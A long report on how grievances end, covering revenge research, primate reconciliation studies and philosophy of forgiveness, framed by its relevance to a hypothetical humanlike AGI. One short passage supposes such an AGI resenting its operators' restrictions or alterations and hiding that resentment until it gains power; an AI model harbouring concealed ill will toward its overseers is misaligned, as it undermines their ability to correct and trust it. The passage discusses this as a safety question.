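# Reconciliation, apology and forgiveness: how grievances fade, and whether they would in a humanlike AGI

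## Grievance, revenge and the ways a grievance ends

A grievance is a lasting belief that someone has wronged you, together with ill will towards them. Some last for decades, others for only a few days. An office example introduces the terms that psychologists, biologists and legal scholars use. Ruth spends a month on a market analysis. Martin, who sits at the next desk, presents it to their manager as his own.

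Martin has harmed Ruth, even if she doesn't know it, in the sense that she lost the credit, and perhaps a promotion, because of what he did. Because he gained from her loss, he also exploited her. Petersen, Sell and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary Psychology and Criminal Justice*, define exploitation as making someone else worse off for one's own benefit.

A harm becomes a grievance only when the person harmed blames someone for it. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) divides the path from harm to dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. Ruth names the harm when she realises that she has lost something. She blames when she decides that the loss is Martin's fault, and she then has a grievance. She claims when she asks Martin to put it right, and if he refuses or stalls, they have a dispute. The paper gives the example of shipyard workers who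 installed asbestos insulation and took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. They had a grievance only once they saw the condition as an injury and held their employer or the manufacturer responsible. Most harms never become disputes, because people do not notice them, blame nobody, or complain to friends rather than to the person responsible. This report adds ill will to the paper's definition of a grievance, because a person can press a claim against an insurance company without wishing it any harm, and such a claim leaves nothing to reconcile.

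Ruth's anger at Martin may be over by the evening, but her grievance can outlast it by years. Jingyuan Sophie Li and colleagues ran four studies of how grudges form, which Dolan (2026) described in *New research sheds light on the psychological recipe for a grudge*. In the first two, 242 and then 694 adults wrote about an unresolved conflict with a romantic partner and rated how hurt and how angry they felt. People who felt both very hurt and very angry held the strongest grudges. In the last study, they randomly assigned 438 students to recall an offence that had left them hurt, angry, both or neither, and those who recalled feeling both again held the strongest grudges. They also tended to judge the offender an immoral person, and this judgement accounted statistically for the effect. Remembered offences vary greatly in severity, so the experiment is less controlled than it sounds. Still,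 it suggests that while Ruth's anger can be about what Martin did, her grievance is partly about what sort of person she now thinks he is.

Revenge is harm that a victim does to an offender, or a benefit that the victim withholds, in return for a harm. ("Victim" and "offender" mean only the party who suffered the harm and the party who did it.) Ruth takes revenge if she withholds figures that Martin needs, so that his next presentation fails, because he took one of her drafts. Punishment is the wider term. It covers any penalty that someone imposes on a person for what that person did, including a reprimand that the manager gives Martin under company rules and without ill will. *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak, 2013) likewise distinguishes revenge from what judges and school principals do on behalf of an institution, and also from self-protection.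 If Ruth stops sharing drafts with Martin so that he cannot take another, she is avoiding him, but if she does it to get back at him, she may well be taking revenge, although an onlooker would see the same behaviour.

### Why a capacity for revenge could evolve

Revenge looks wasteful. Nothing Ruth does to Martin will bring back her month of work, and hurting him takes effort and carries risk. *Moral Foundations and Support for Revenge* (2026) traces a long-standing view in the psychological literature that revenge balances suffering, and that avengers act for the satisfaction of seeing the offender suffer. McCullough and colleagues do not deny the satisfaction, but they argue that it needs explaining, since we would not expect natural selection to produce a taste for something that involves effort and risk unless it brought some advantage.

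The advantage they propose is deterrence. Suppose an offender gains 2 from an act that makes the victim lose 1, and the victim's retaliation makes the offender lose 3. The offender ends up worse off, but the victim is protected only if the offender expects the same response next time. If the offender puts the probability of retaliation at p, the expected gain from offending again is 2 − 3p, which is negative when p is above two thirds. The offender therefore has to connect the retaliation with the offence and treat it as a sign of what the victim will do in future. Data from five laboratory studies by Molm, in which pairs of people bargained over 250 rounds, are consistent with this. Pairs who punished in response to a partner's punishment ended up rewarding each other more often, while pairs who punished regardless of what the partner had done rewarded each other less.

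Deterrence changes behaviour but doesn't necessarily produce goodwill. McCullough and colleagues explain this with the welfare tradeoff ratio, the weight one person gives to another's welfare relative to their own. At a ratio of 1:2, Martin would make Ruth lose up to 2 to gain 1 for himself. People can apply one ratio when the other person can find out and respond (the "monitored" ratio) and a different one when there will be no consequences (the "intrinsic" ratio). Revenge raises the monitored ratio, so Martin becomes careful around Ruth at work but may go on speaking badly of her in private.

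There is good evidence that the prospect of retaliation restrains people. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Offers are typically about 40% of the sum, compared with about 28% in the Dictator Game, where the recipient cannot reject the offer. In an experiment that Diamond published in 1977, an accomplice of the researcher harshly criticised essays by undergraduate men, who returned a day later to give the critic what they believed were electric shocks. The men who expected to swap places afterwards gave weaker shocks. The desire for revenge is widespread. In 90% of the 186 societies that Ericksen and Horton coded, people either practised blood feuds or individual retaliation or had formally outlawed them. For most of the rest, the data were missing or contradictory.

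None of this settles whether revenge evolved because it deters. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, players contributed to a common pot, could pay to fine one another, and moved to a new group after every round. Players paid for fines even though they could not profit from reforming a stingy partner. Fehr and Gächter called this altruism, because the benefit went to the stingy player's next group. McCullough and colleagues think it more likely that the players were taking revenge, and that a psychology suited to small groups in which people kept meeting was misfiring among strangers. In a similar game by Carpenter and Matthews, 90% of players spent nothing on punishing people outside their own group, which fits this view. But calling such revenge a misfire lets the deterrence account explain away cases in which revenge deters nobody. Some animals also retaliate with no obvious deterrent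 effect, so the motive may have existed before humans used it for deterrence.

Friedman and Singh (2003), in *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*, argue that vengefulness is hard to establish and tends to erode because taking revenge harms the avenger. A slightly vengeful individual suffers that harm without frightening anyone, and a bluffer who only looks vengeful gets the benefit of deterrence without taking revenge. They think small groups can overcome both obstacles when dealings with outsiders also matter, partly through the group's own norms.

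Revenge has considerable drawbacks even for someone already capable of it. Martin may be the only person in the office who can build the models Ruth relies on, and if she makes an enemy of him, she loses his help and has to find someone else she can learn to trust. He can also retaliate. In repeated games, two players who answer every bad move with another can get stuck in mutual retaliation after a single mistake. When mistakes are possible, strategies that sometimes let a bad move pass elicit more cooperation. *An eye for an eye, a tooth for a tooth* (2012) describes a feud in northwestern Albania that began when someone injured a football player in a quarrel after a game. The player's teammates shot a relative of the suspected attacker, and the men of the families involved no longer dare to leave their homes. People in such feuds often cannot remember what started them.

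Courts and police can take the place of some private revenge. Ericksen and Horton found that feuding gives way to formal adjudication as outside powers impose the rule of law. In *What Does Revenge Want?*, McCullough (2015) expects that institutions designed to deter could satisfy some of the desire for revenge by other means.

### How a grievance ends or goes quiet

A grievance can end, or only stop showing, through the passage of time, revenge, avoidance, indifference, the discovery that nobody did wrong, or repair. Observers often can't tell which of these has happened from the victim's outward calm. A weak victim may leave a strong offender alone only because retaliation would bring worse treatment. If Martin were Ruth's manager, her silence wouldn't show that she had stopped resenting him.

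Time seems mostly to weaken a grievance. Van Monsjou (2018) interviewed people who held a grudge for *Holding Grudges*. They said their feelings had weakened as other concerns took over but had never quite left, and a song or news about the offender could bring them back almost as strongly as at first. One woman thought she had moved on until the offender contacted her on Facebook, when she found she was as angry as before. The study included only about 20 interviews, all with people whose grudge had survived, so it can't show how many grievances disappear altogether with time, though presumably many small ones do.

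Revenge can leave people feeling worse than they expected and keep them thinking about the offender. In *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge*, Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert (2008) had 48 students play an investment game with three partners, whose moves a computer simulated. One partner urged everyone to cooperate and then kept her own money. Fifteen students could pay to fine her, and 14 did. Their mood afterwards averaged 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.8 among students who could not fine her. Students who only imagined fining her predicted a mood of 4.5. Ten minutes later, the punishers were also still thinking about her more than those who could not punish her (4.3 compared with 2.7, also on a seven-point scale). The researchers suggest that people who cannot punish tend to decide that the offence was trivial and turn to something else.

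Those groups were small and the stakes were a few dollars, and later findings are more favorable to revenge. *Sweet or Bitter?* (Dyduch-Hazar and Kjaervik) pooled 98 samples with 14,238 participants. Revenge was weakly associated with pleasant feelings (a correlation of 0.19) and had no reliable link with unpleasant ones overall. The pleasure was greatest during the act and then subsided. The best evidence on whether revenge also reduces ill will is mixed. Dyduch-Hazar, Mrozinski and Golec de Zavala (2024), in *The Pleasure of Revenge Predicts Both Vengeful and Benevolent Motivations Toward the Provocateur*, report three studies with 860 participants. People who enjoyed their revenge more were afterwards more inclined to treat the offender well, but also more inclined to take further revenge, and the second link was more consistent. Revenge offers some relief but cannot be relied on to end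 a grievance, and it may well give the offender a grievance too.

Avoiding the offender prevents new harm and open quarrels, but the ill will remains. Nearly everyone van Monsjou interviewed had cut the offender off or wished they could, some for safety and others to punish. One had recurring dreams of making up with a former friend, which felt almost like nightmares. Avoidance can also be difficult. Several participants could not realistically break with a family member, and Ruth would have to change jobs.

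Indifference goes further, because the victim stops caring about the offender. McClelland (2020), in *A Plea for Indifference*, complains that researchers write as if revenge were the only alternative to forgiveness. He describes caring as an investment that exposes a person to loss, and indifference as the withdrawal of that investment, often by putting time and attention into someone or something else. This can take years. If it succeeds, the victim no longer feels ill will, or any wish for the offender's company or success. If Ruth became indifferent to Martin, she could share an office with him peacefully but would have no particular reason to help him. McClelland's case for indifference is mainly conceptual, and he does not measure how many victims achieve it.

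Sometimes the belief behind a grievance turns out to be false. Ruth may learn that Martin's slides did carry her name and that the manager's assistant deleted it. She has still lost the credit, but she no longer has grounds to blame Martin, so her ill will towards him should end. A victim can also be wrong to stop blaming someone. Felstiner and colleagues warn that those responsible for an injury may manipulate what the injured people know about it. A grievance that ends because of a lie can return when the victim discovers the lie.

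Repair removes ill will while both sides still agree that a wrong took place. Martin might apologise, tell the manager the truth or offer Ruth the lead on the next project. Monkeys and apes do something comparable when they groom or embrace a former opponent soon after a fight. In people, the inner part of repair is forgiveness, a turn away from revenge and avoidance and towards goodwill. It seems to depend largely on how much the victim still stands to gain from the offender and how likely the offender seems to repeat the harm. Old attitudes and sensitivities may remain even after successful repair. Felstiner and colleagues held that people "never completely let bygones be bygones", and that what remains affects the next conflict. They meant this as a general observation about disputes and did not quantify it.

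### Humanlike AGI

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an AI system able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. A *humanlike AGI* is a hypothetical AGI whose motivations come from drives modelled on human social drives, such as the wish for others' approval. The people who run such a system will sometimes restrict it, alter it or refuse what it wants. If it could care how people treat it, it might also be able to resent this treatment. An agent that can feel resentment is safer if the resentment can fade. How the resentment ends also matters, because an agent that has only stopped showing it may act on it later, when it has more power.

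## Reconciliation after fights among primates

In *Reconciliation and consolation among chimpanzees*, de Waal and van Roosmalen (1979) found that chimpanzees at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands who had just fought often came together again, with kisses, embraces, touches and outstretched hands. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, had long assumed that aggression drives animals apart. The paper defines reconciliation as friendly contact between the former opponents, and consolation as contact between the victim and an animal that had taken no part in the fight. Kissing was typical of reconciliation and embracing of consolation.

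The colony had 20 chimpanzees, and observers followed the participants for 45 minutes after each of 350 aggressive episodes. If a chimpanzee had chosen partners at random from its 19 companions, about 5.3% of its friendly contacts would have been with its opponent. In the first five minutes after a fight, 30% were.

Preuschoft, Wang and colleagues (2002) point out in *Reconciliation in Captive Chimpanzees* that the Arnhem observers did not record how often the same two animals made contact when they hadn't been fighting. Two chimpanzees who spend their days together have more occasions to quarrel and also groom each other more, so they might be in contact after a fight simply because they usually are.

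### The matched-control method

Most researchers follow a procedure that de Waal and Yoshihara introduced in a 1983 study of rhesus monkeys. An observer watches one of the opponents for a fixed time after the fight, often 10 or 15 minutes, and notes when it first has friendly contact with the other. As a matched control, the observer watches the same animal for the same length of time on the next suitable day, at about the same hour, provided that it hasn't just been in another fight.

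Opponents count as an *attracted* pair if they made contact only after the fight, or sooner after the fight than in the control period. They are a *dispersed* pair if they made contact only in the control period, or sooner then than after the fight. They are a *neutral* pair if they made contact at the same time in both periods or not at all. Each fight counts as a separate pair, so two animals who fight five times contribute five pairs.

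The conciliatory tendency combines these counts:

conciliatory tendency = (attracted pairs − dispersed pairs) ÷ all pairs

Suppose observers record 100 pairs, of which 45 are attracted, 15 dispersed and 40 neutral. The conciliatory tendency is (45 − 15) ÷ 100, or 30%. De Waal and Yoshihara originally used the attracted pairs alone, which would give 45%. But some of those 45 pairs would have met anyway, and the longer observers watch, the more chance meetings they will count. If fighting made no difference to friendly contact, chance should produce about as many dispersed pairs as attracted ones. Veenema and colleagues therefore proposed subtracting the dispersed pairs in 1994, and this is now the standard method.

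Preuschoft's group was the first to apply the full method to chimpanzees, at the Yerkes primate centre in Georgia, USA.

 

Preuschoft and colleagues followed 16 animals there for 15 minutes after each of almost 300 conflicts. Because several animals can join one fight, the conflicts yielded 401 pairs, of which 166 were attracted, 19 dispersed and 216 neutral. The conciliatory tendency averaged 41% across the 16 animals and ranged from 20% to 69%. The former opponent was the partner in 41% of an animal's friendly contacts after a fight, compared with 13% in the control periods. The researchers also considered whether chimpanzees are more sociable whenever they are worked up. The tendency was somewhat lower when the control period had been lively, but the difference was not statistically significant.

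So the Arnhem result held with the better method too. Reconciliation is still far from automatic, since more than half of the pairs in this group were neutral.

### Why former opponents might make contact

The leading explanation treats a relationship as an investment, an idea that goes back to a 1978 paper by Hans Kummer. A monkey may depend on a companion for grooming, for help in fights or for tolerance at a feeding site, and a fight puts those benefits at risk. Friendly contact afterward would repair the relationship. De Waal (2000), in *Primates*, argues more broadly that animals who need one another's help to survive have to restrain their aggression to keep beneficial relationships. If this valuable-relationships account is right, a fight should disturb the relationship, friendly contact should restore it, and opponents should reconcile most often when they have the most to lose.

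A second explanation is that reconciliation relieves the stress both animals feel just after a fight, when neither can be sure whether the other will attack again. Aureli, Van Schaik and Van Hooff (1989), in *Functional aspects of reconciliation among captive long-tailed macaques (Macaca fascicularis)*, examined the hypothesis that reconciliation works partly by reducing the victim's acute stress. If so, signs of anxiety should rise after a fight and fall after contact. Contact should also be more common, or more elaborate, when the opponent is hard to predict. This explanation is compatible with the first. A fight with a valuable partner may cause more anxiety than a fight with an unimportant one, and this anxiety may move the animal to seek contact.

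The anthropologist Joan Silk doubts that the main function of reconciliation is to repair relationships. She suggests that animals make contact to signal benign intent, showing that the fight is over and they mean no harm. The signaller may want something immediate, such as food beside the other animal. A grunt could be enough for that, even if the two have no relationship worth saving. Some researchers see the two explanations as complementary, but Silk points out that they predict different patterns. If she is right, reconciliation should depend on what an animal wants at that moment and need not change the relationship in the long run. She also suspects that the repair explanation has lasted partly because it resembles how people think about their own quarrels.

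Liverpool John Moores University's *How monkeys make friends and influence each other* reports that friendly contact after a fight makes renewed aggression less likely and appears to restore tolerance and cooperation between friends. Lazzaroni and colleagues reported in 2017 that it also reduced further attacks on victims in a family of captive arctic wolves. In long-tailed macaques, victims scratch themselves more than usual after a fight, which primatologists take as a sign of anxiety, but they settle down sooner if they have reconciled with the aggressor.

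These effects do little to decide between the explanations, because contact should reduce later attacks whether it repairs the relationship, calms the opponent or merely signals that the fight is over. It is also unclear whether contact causes the drop in attacks, since opponents who are already calming down may be both more likely to make contact and less likely to fight again.

### Tests of relationship value

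Most tests of the valuable-relationships account look for a link between reconciliation and how close two animals are or how useful they are to each other. In many species, relatives reconcile more than non-relatives. Mountain gorilla females depend on a dominant male for protection, and David Watts found that in two wild groups, reconciliation happened only between males and females.

Results from the Yerkes chimpanzees were mixed. Preuschoft and colleagues sorted each animal's companions by how often they had groomed or sat in contact with it over the year. The chimpanzees reconciled more with close friends than with animals they never groomed, although only seven individuals had fought with companions of every kind and could be included in the analysis. The researchers then sorted companions by how often they had helped the animal when another attacked it. This made no difference to reconciliation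 among the 12 chimpanzees they could compare. That is awkward for the account, since help in a fight is one of the clearest benefits one chimpanzee can give another.

They suggest that support showed no effect because most animals got nearly all their help from one powerful individual, usually the adult male or their mother, who may have needed little from them in return. But among wild adult males at Ngogo in Uganda, allies were particularly likely to reconcile. The same kind of relationship can also be worth more in one group than in another. At Arnhem, adult males reconciled with each other more than females did. At Yerkes, where six of the females had lived together for over ten years, pairs of adult females had the highest average of any class, 58%.

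All of this evidence is correlational. Friends may reconcile because the friendship is valuable, because they like each other's company, or because they are less afraid to approach each other. Researchers rarely know how much a given relationship adds to an animal's survival or reproduction, so they infer its value from grooming and kinship.

Marina Cords and Sylvie Thurnheer avoided this difficulty by changing how valuable partners were to each other. For *Reconciliation with valuable partners by long-tailed macaques* (1993), they measured how often a small number of pairs of captive macaques reconciled after a fight. They then trained each pair on a feeding task in which neither animal could get food unless both took part, side by side. After the training, the macaques reconciled about three times as often.

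This is the best evidence for the account in animals, because the macaques' need for each other grew while the individuals, their kinship and their personalities stayed the same. But learning the task may also have made them more used to sitting together peacefully, which could have made an approach easier after a fight however useful the partner was. The experiment also shows only that usefulness can raise the rate of reconciliation, not how much of the variation among wild animals it explains. Psychologists have since tested the same idea in people.

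Comparisons between macaque species suggest that reconciliation depends on more than the value of a particular partner. Rhesus macaques have strict hierarchies and favour their relatives, while Tonkean macaques are more tolerant. *A comparative study of reconciliation in rhesus and Tonkean macaques* (Demaria and Thierry, 2001) found that the conciliatory tendency among unrelated females was five times as high in the Tonkean group. Rhesus macaques reconciled more with kin than with others, but Tonkean macaques did not. Stumptail macaques also reconcile at high rates, often with a ritual in which one animal presents its hindquarters and the other clasps them. *Comparison of the reconciliation behavior of stumptail and rhesus macaques* (de Waal and Ren, 1988) could not show that stumptails with closer bonds reconciled more.

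De Waal and Ren assume that stumptails reconcile so widely because staying together as a group has great survival value in the wild. That may be true, but it makes the account harder to test. If the value of a relationship explains why some pairs reconcile more, and the value of the whole group explains why all pairs reconcile equally, then almost any pattern will fit unless someone measures value independently.

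Liverpool John Moores University describes another experiment by de Waal, in which young rhesus macaques lived with stumptails and came to reconcile about three times as often. So a species' usual rate of reconciliation is not fixed, and young animals can apparently learn to make peace from their companions.

### Wild geladas

Geladas are monkeys that graze in the highlands of Ethiopia. They live in units, typically one leading male with up to a dozen females and their young, and many units feed near one another. Captive geladas reconcile, but an earlier study of a wild population found no evidence of it. *Relationship Value, Emotion, and Uncertainty Shape Conflict−Resolution Communication in a Wild Primate* (Pedruzzi, Galotti and colleagues, 2026) reports a new search for reconciliation in 17 units at Debre Libanos, using video cameras and directional microphones.

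Pedruzzi and colleagues matched 305 fights with control periods and watched the opponents for up to three minutes each time. Friendly signals or contact followed 151 fights, about half, but occurred in only 19 control periods. The signals usually began within seconds, and most were calls, so an observer who counted only grooming and touching would have missed many of them. The researchers think their recordings and larger sample explain why they found what the earlier study did not.

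The researchers measured how closely two animals were bonded by how much they groomed each other. In 255 fights with complete data, bond strength did not predict whether opponents made peace. In the 126 peacemaking cases that the researchers could analyse fully, stronger bonds predicted more elaborate signals. A simple case might be one short series of grunts, while an elaborate one might combine two kinds of call with a facial expression and grooming.

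The second result is not very firm. Bond strength had no clear effect on how long the signalling lasted. Its effects on the mix of signals and on an overall score of complexity were positive, but the range of plausible values for each started at zero or barely above it. The failure to find a link between bond strength and whether geladas made peace is a bigger problem for the valuable-relationships account, because that link is its main prediction.

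Grooming may be a poor measure of a relationship's value here. Peacemaking was much more likely when the aggressor was male. A leading male needs to keep bonds, largely without force, with several females who are mostly unrelated to him. If nearly all of these females are valuable to him, differences in grooming would do little to predict whether he makes peace. This is a reasonable defence of the account, but the researchers offered it after seeing the results, and the sex of the victim made no difference.

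Uncertainty also had some influence on signalling. Unrelated opponents exchanged longer and more elaborate signals than relatives did, as expected if relatives are easier to predict. Signalling also lasted longer when the victim had screamed for longer, and it was more complex when the aggressor ranked far above the victim. But signals were no more elaborate between opponents close in rank, whose next encounter should be the hardest to predict, or after fiercer fights.

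The calls fit Silk's view well because they are quick and take little effort. An aggressor can grunt from a safe distance, and both animals can then go back to grazing. Playback experiments with other primates, in which researchers broadcast recorded calls, indicate that calls can make later friendly behaviour more likely. These experiments also make it easier to tell cause from effect, because the researcher decides when the victim hears the call. Pedruzzi and colleagues accept that their data may not distinguish repairing a relationship from simply signalling peaceful intent.

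### Wolves, and species that do not reconcile

Researchers have also reported reconciliation in animals other than primates, including goats, hyenas, dolphins and ravens. Wolves are a useful comparison because pack members hunt, breed and defend their territory together, so they should have a lot to lose from a lasting quarrel. Dogs form looser groups, and studies have produced conflicting results on whether they reconcile.

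Amici, Liebal and colleagues (2026), in *Differences in post-conflict behaviour in wolves and dog-admixed wolves*, compared 20 captive wolves with 13 captive wolves that had some dog ancestry. They recorded 135 conflicts and watched for two minutes after each. Friendly contact with the aggressor came first after 36% of the conflicts among the admixed wolves and 22% among the other wolves. But the admixed wolves also made a lot of friendly contact in the control periods. The conciliatory tendency, which allows for this, was 12% for the admixed wolves and 29% for the others. With only 18 victims in all, the difference was not statistically significant.

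Among the wolves without dog ancestry, friendly contact after a fight was more likely between closely bonded animals, as the valuable-relationships account predicts. Among the wolves with dog ancestry, bond strength had no such effect, but contact was more likely when the opponents were further apart in rank. This suggests that fear of a stronger animal may have mattered more than the value of the relationship. The analysis pooled contact with the aggressor and contact with other pack members, and found no sign that these effects differed between the two, so it supports a general tendency to seek out close companions after a fight at least as much as a tendency to repair the damaged relationship. The wolves with dog ancestry also lived in smaller groups, with different histories and enclosures, so ancestry may not explain the difference between the two sets of wolves.

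Conciliatory tendency varies a good deal even within a species. Earlier studies of wolves put it at 22%, 47% and 53%. For chimpanzees, the Yerkes study found 41%, but Amici and colleagues cite a later one that found 16%. Researchers watch for different lengths of time, count different behaviours as friendly and study groups with different compositions, so ranking species by these percentages would not mean much.

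Researchers have looked for reconciliation in some species and not found it. CARTA's *Reconciliation*, an entry in a reference work on human origins, gives red-bellied tamarins and meerkats as examples. Tamarins quickly go back to what they were doing after a quarrel, while meerkat victims submit to the aggressor or keep away from it. Orangutans are the only great ape in which nobody has demonstrated reconciliation, but they spend much of their time alone, so researchers have had less chance to see it. Among macaques, the more tolerant species reconcile more. In one forest in Madagascar, however, diademed sifakas reconciled and brown lemurs did not, even though the sifakas had the steeper hierarchy.

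The meerkats' lack of reconciliation is fairly easy to explain, since a strict hierarchy can settle a conflict without friendly contact. Tamarins are harder to explain. They raise their young together and face many predators, so their relationships should be very valuable, yet they don't reconcile. The usual explanation is that their relationships are so secure that quarrels don't damage them. This is plausible, and it adds a useful condition to the account, which now predicts reconciliation when a relationship is valuable and the fight has put it at risk. But the condition also makes the account harder to test, because researchers would need to show separately that fights disturb relationships in the species that reconcile and leave them intact in those that don't.

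### Comfort from bystanders

Comfort from a bystander can also calm an animal after a fight, without any contact with its opponent. In *Affiliation as a Social Tension Buffer in the Aftermath of Street Fights*, Pighini, Norscia and colleagues (2026) reserve the word consolation for contact that a bystander offers spontaneously and that relieves the victim's stress. Much of the friendly contact between victims and bystanders does not meet this definition. In the wolf study, victims had sought 77% of such contacts among the admixed wolves and 89% among the others, and Amici and colleagues conclude that this leaves little room for real consolation. Aureli and Van Schaik (1991) found reconciliation between victims and aggressors in long-tailed macaques, but no consolation.

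A bystander who makes friendly contact after a fight may be protecting itself, because an aroused aggressor sometimes turns on an uninvolved animal (Clay and de Waal, 2014). In a few species, including chimpanzees, Clay and de Waal think bystanders act more from a wish to relieve the distress of a relative or close companion. They infer this motive from the apparent absence of a purely selfish benefit, which is weaker than direct evidence. Romero and de Waal (2010) tested the alternatives in chimpanzees, and their results favoured stress reduction over both self-protection and making peace on the aggressor's behalf.

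Bystanders also sometimes make friendly contact with each other after a fight. Cordoni, Perri and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Aggression on Bystanders*, studied 15 chimpanzees at a French zoo and found a small but real tendency to do this, of about 6%. Other animals attacked the bystanders less often when they did, but scratching, yawning and other signs of anxiety did not decrease. Friendly contact can evidently protect animals without calming them, so a drop in attacks is not proof that they feel better.

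At Chester Zoo, chimpanzees received consolation more often when they had not reconciled with their opponents, so consolation may serve as a substitute for reconciliation. It can only be a partial substitute, because grooming by friends may stop a victim's scratching but does not change its relationship with the animal that bit it.

### What behaviour shows about an inner change

The matched-control method can show that former opponents make friendly contact sooner than they would have without a fight, and that they prefer each other to the rest of the group. Counts of scratching and later attacks can show that this contact goes along with less anxiety and less fighting. This is reasonable evidence that the animals' internal states have changed, even if the only change is that they are less afraid.

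Reconciliation after a fight doesn't show that the victim had a grievance. A grievance includes a belief that someone has done wrong, and a monkey that flees and then returns may only have been frightened. If so, reconciliation would end its fear, and there would be no ill will to remove.

Friendly contact also doesn't show that ill will, where it exists, has gone. The aggressor made the first move in 121 of the 151 gelada cases, and both animals gave friendly signals in only 64. In most cases, then, only one animal signalled, and presumably that was usually the aggressor. Its behaviour is some evidence of its own intentions but very little evidence of forgiveness, which is a change in the victim. Wolf victims did make the first move in about nine out of ten reconciliations, but a weaker animal may approach a stronger one to appease it, and an appeasing victim can look just like one that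 has lost all ill will.

How the victim treats the aggressor later, when it has nothing to fear and nothing to gain at that moment, would be better evidence of lasting goodwill than a kiss in the first few minutes after the fight. A chimpanzee might help its former attacker in another fight, or it might join in against it. An observer who stops watching after fifteen minutes will rarely see these choices.

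## Forgiveness and what it is not

Forgiveness is a change in a victim's motivation. The victim becomes less inclined to take revenge on the offender or avoid them, and more inclined to show them goodwill, despite what they did. *On the Form and Function of Forgiving* (McCullough, Luna and colleagues, 2010) takes this definition from a 1997 paper. Other researchers put more weight on compassion or describe forgiving as cancelling a debt, but all of them treat it as a change over time.

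Philosophers usually add that the victim must still think the act was wrong. Hieronymi (2001), in *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness*, lists three beliefs that a forgiver has to keep: that the act was a serious wrong, that the offender is someone we can expect better of, and that the victim should not be treated that way. If Ruth stops resenting Martin by giving up one of these, she isn't forgiving him. But Hieronymi accepts, in The New Inquiry's *We don’t all mean the same thing by 'blame'*, that people can forgive badly or clumsily.

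### How forgiveness differs from similar responses

If Ruth learned that the manager had given Martin the analysis as an old company file, she should excuse Martin, because there would be nothing to forgive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the usual grounds for excusing someone as coercion, lack of choice, serious cognitive impairment and blameless ignorance. Most philosophers think you can't both excuse and forgive someone for the same thing, because forgiving them means you still hold them to blame, though a few disagree. A partial excuse can leave something to forgive. If Martin knew that a colleague had written the file but didn't know it was Ruth, she might excuse the personal slight and still have the theft to forgive.

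Ruth would be condoning the theft if she told herself that taking other people's work was acceptable in that office. Jean Hampton, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines condoning as dropping the judgement that an act was wrong and accepting it without protest, when it ought to warrant protest. People can also condone what they still disapprove of, as when a manager puts up with Martin's conduct because he brings in clients. Hieronymi gives examples that look more generous. A victim who decides she couldn't have expected any better of the offender has lowered her opinion of him, and one who thinks her own past misdeeds disqualify her from complaining has given up her claim to decent treatment.

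Forgetting a wrong removes resentment without changing how the person judges it. If Ruth forgot the whole affair and then came across the old slides, her anger might return in full. Hieronymi similarly argues that taking a pill to get rid of resentment would not count as forgiving. Lacey and Pickard (2015), in *To Blame or to Forgive?*, hold that a forgiver must remain clearly aware of the wrongdoing.

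Pardoning concerns the penalty. If the company gives Martin a formal warning and a director later withdraws it, Ruth may resent Martin as much as before. She could also have forgiven him while the warning stood. Lacey and Pickard distinguish forgiveness from mercy in the same way, since only someone with the power to punish can show mercy. A powerless victim can forgive a powerful offender, and a victim can still wonder whether to forgive after the offender has served the full sentence.

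Giving up revenge out of fear is not forgiveness either. If Ruth drops a plan to withhold figures from Martin only because he has become head of her department, she still wants revenge, and might take it if he lost the post.

Forgiveness and reconciliation can each happen without the other. A woman whose father neglected her may forgive him ten years after his death, when friendly contact is impossible. Ruth may have lunch with Martin and finish a project with him on time while hoping that his next presentation goes badly. In *The Science of Forgiveness*, Worthington (2020) writes that forgiveness happens "inside people's skin" and reconciliation happens between people. He thinks reconciliation requires both people to be committed to being trustworthy, which is more than the friendly contact that primatologists count.

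A victim can also forgive without trusting the offender again. A man may forgive his brother for gambling away a loan and still refuse to lend him more. Hieronymi explains that to accept an apology as sincere, the man only has to believe that his brother does not now intend to do it again, not that he never will.

### Deciding to forgive and feeling forgiveness

Many psychologists distinguish deciding to forgive from emotional forgiveness. Worthington describes the decision as mainly one to try to act differently, by seeking no payback and treating the offender as a person of value. People may struggle over it, but once they decide, it is done, "like turning on a light". Emotional forgiveness is usually gradual. Empathy or compassion replaces bitterness until the victim feels neutral and, if the relationship is valuable, perhaps warm again. In an interview with the Templeton World Charity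 Foundation, Worthington said that people can often decide to forgive with less "rigmarole" than it takes to change their feelings.

Behaviour can improve while resentment remains. Ruth can decide to share her figures with Martin again every week, but she can't decide to stop tensing up when he speaks in meetings. If forgiveness is a change in motives, her decision is only part of it. She still has an old wish that conflicts with her new intention, and she won't have fully forgiven him until that wish is gone. Her good behaviour could even delay forgiveness, because Martin may conclude that all is well and never apologise.

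Worthington's own programme, REACH, works on both the decision to forgive and the feelings. Participants recall the hurt, try to empathise with the offender, offer forgiveness as an unselfish gift and commit to it in a note to themselves. Worthington thinks almost everyone will later doubt that they have forgiven, and participants reread the note when they do. Robert Enright's programme takes people through examining the harm, deciding to forgive, trying to understand the offender and looking for meaning in what they suffered. Worthington reports that the two programmes work equally well for the same number of hours, though he is not a neutral judge. He also says that no experiment shows people going through such phases on their own.

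### Is there a reason to stop resenting?

Ruth's resentment may be ruining her sleep, which is a good reason to want to be rid of it. It isn't a reason to think Martin doesn't deserve it. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan observes that people often treat the fact that anger is counterproductive as a decisive reason against it, as when they tell women that feminism would progress faster if they were less shrill. The philosophical puzzle about forgiveness leaves such costs aside and asks whether resentment can stop being justified when the wrong was real:

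1. Ruth resents Martin because he is responsible for a serious wrong against her.
2. If she forgives him, she still believes this. Otherwise she would be excusing or condoning what he did.
3. Nothing Martin does now can change what he did then.
4. So her reason for resenting him is as good as it was on the first day.
5. So she has no reason to stop, unless she stops believing that he wronged her.

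Lacey and Pickard discuss a related puzzle from Lucy Allais. Forgiving seems to mean ceasing to blame, but if blaming means holding someone responsible, a victim who stops blaming has nothing left to forgive. They answer that we can hold people responsible without hostile feelings, and point to clinicians who do so with patients whose behaviour harms others. A clinician may suspend a patient from a therapy group and still act with concern and respect. So Ruth can hold Martin responsible without resenting him, which makes forgiveness possible but doesn't give her a reason to forgive.

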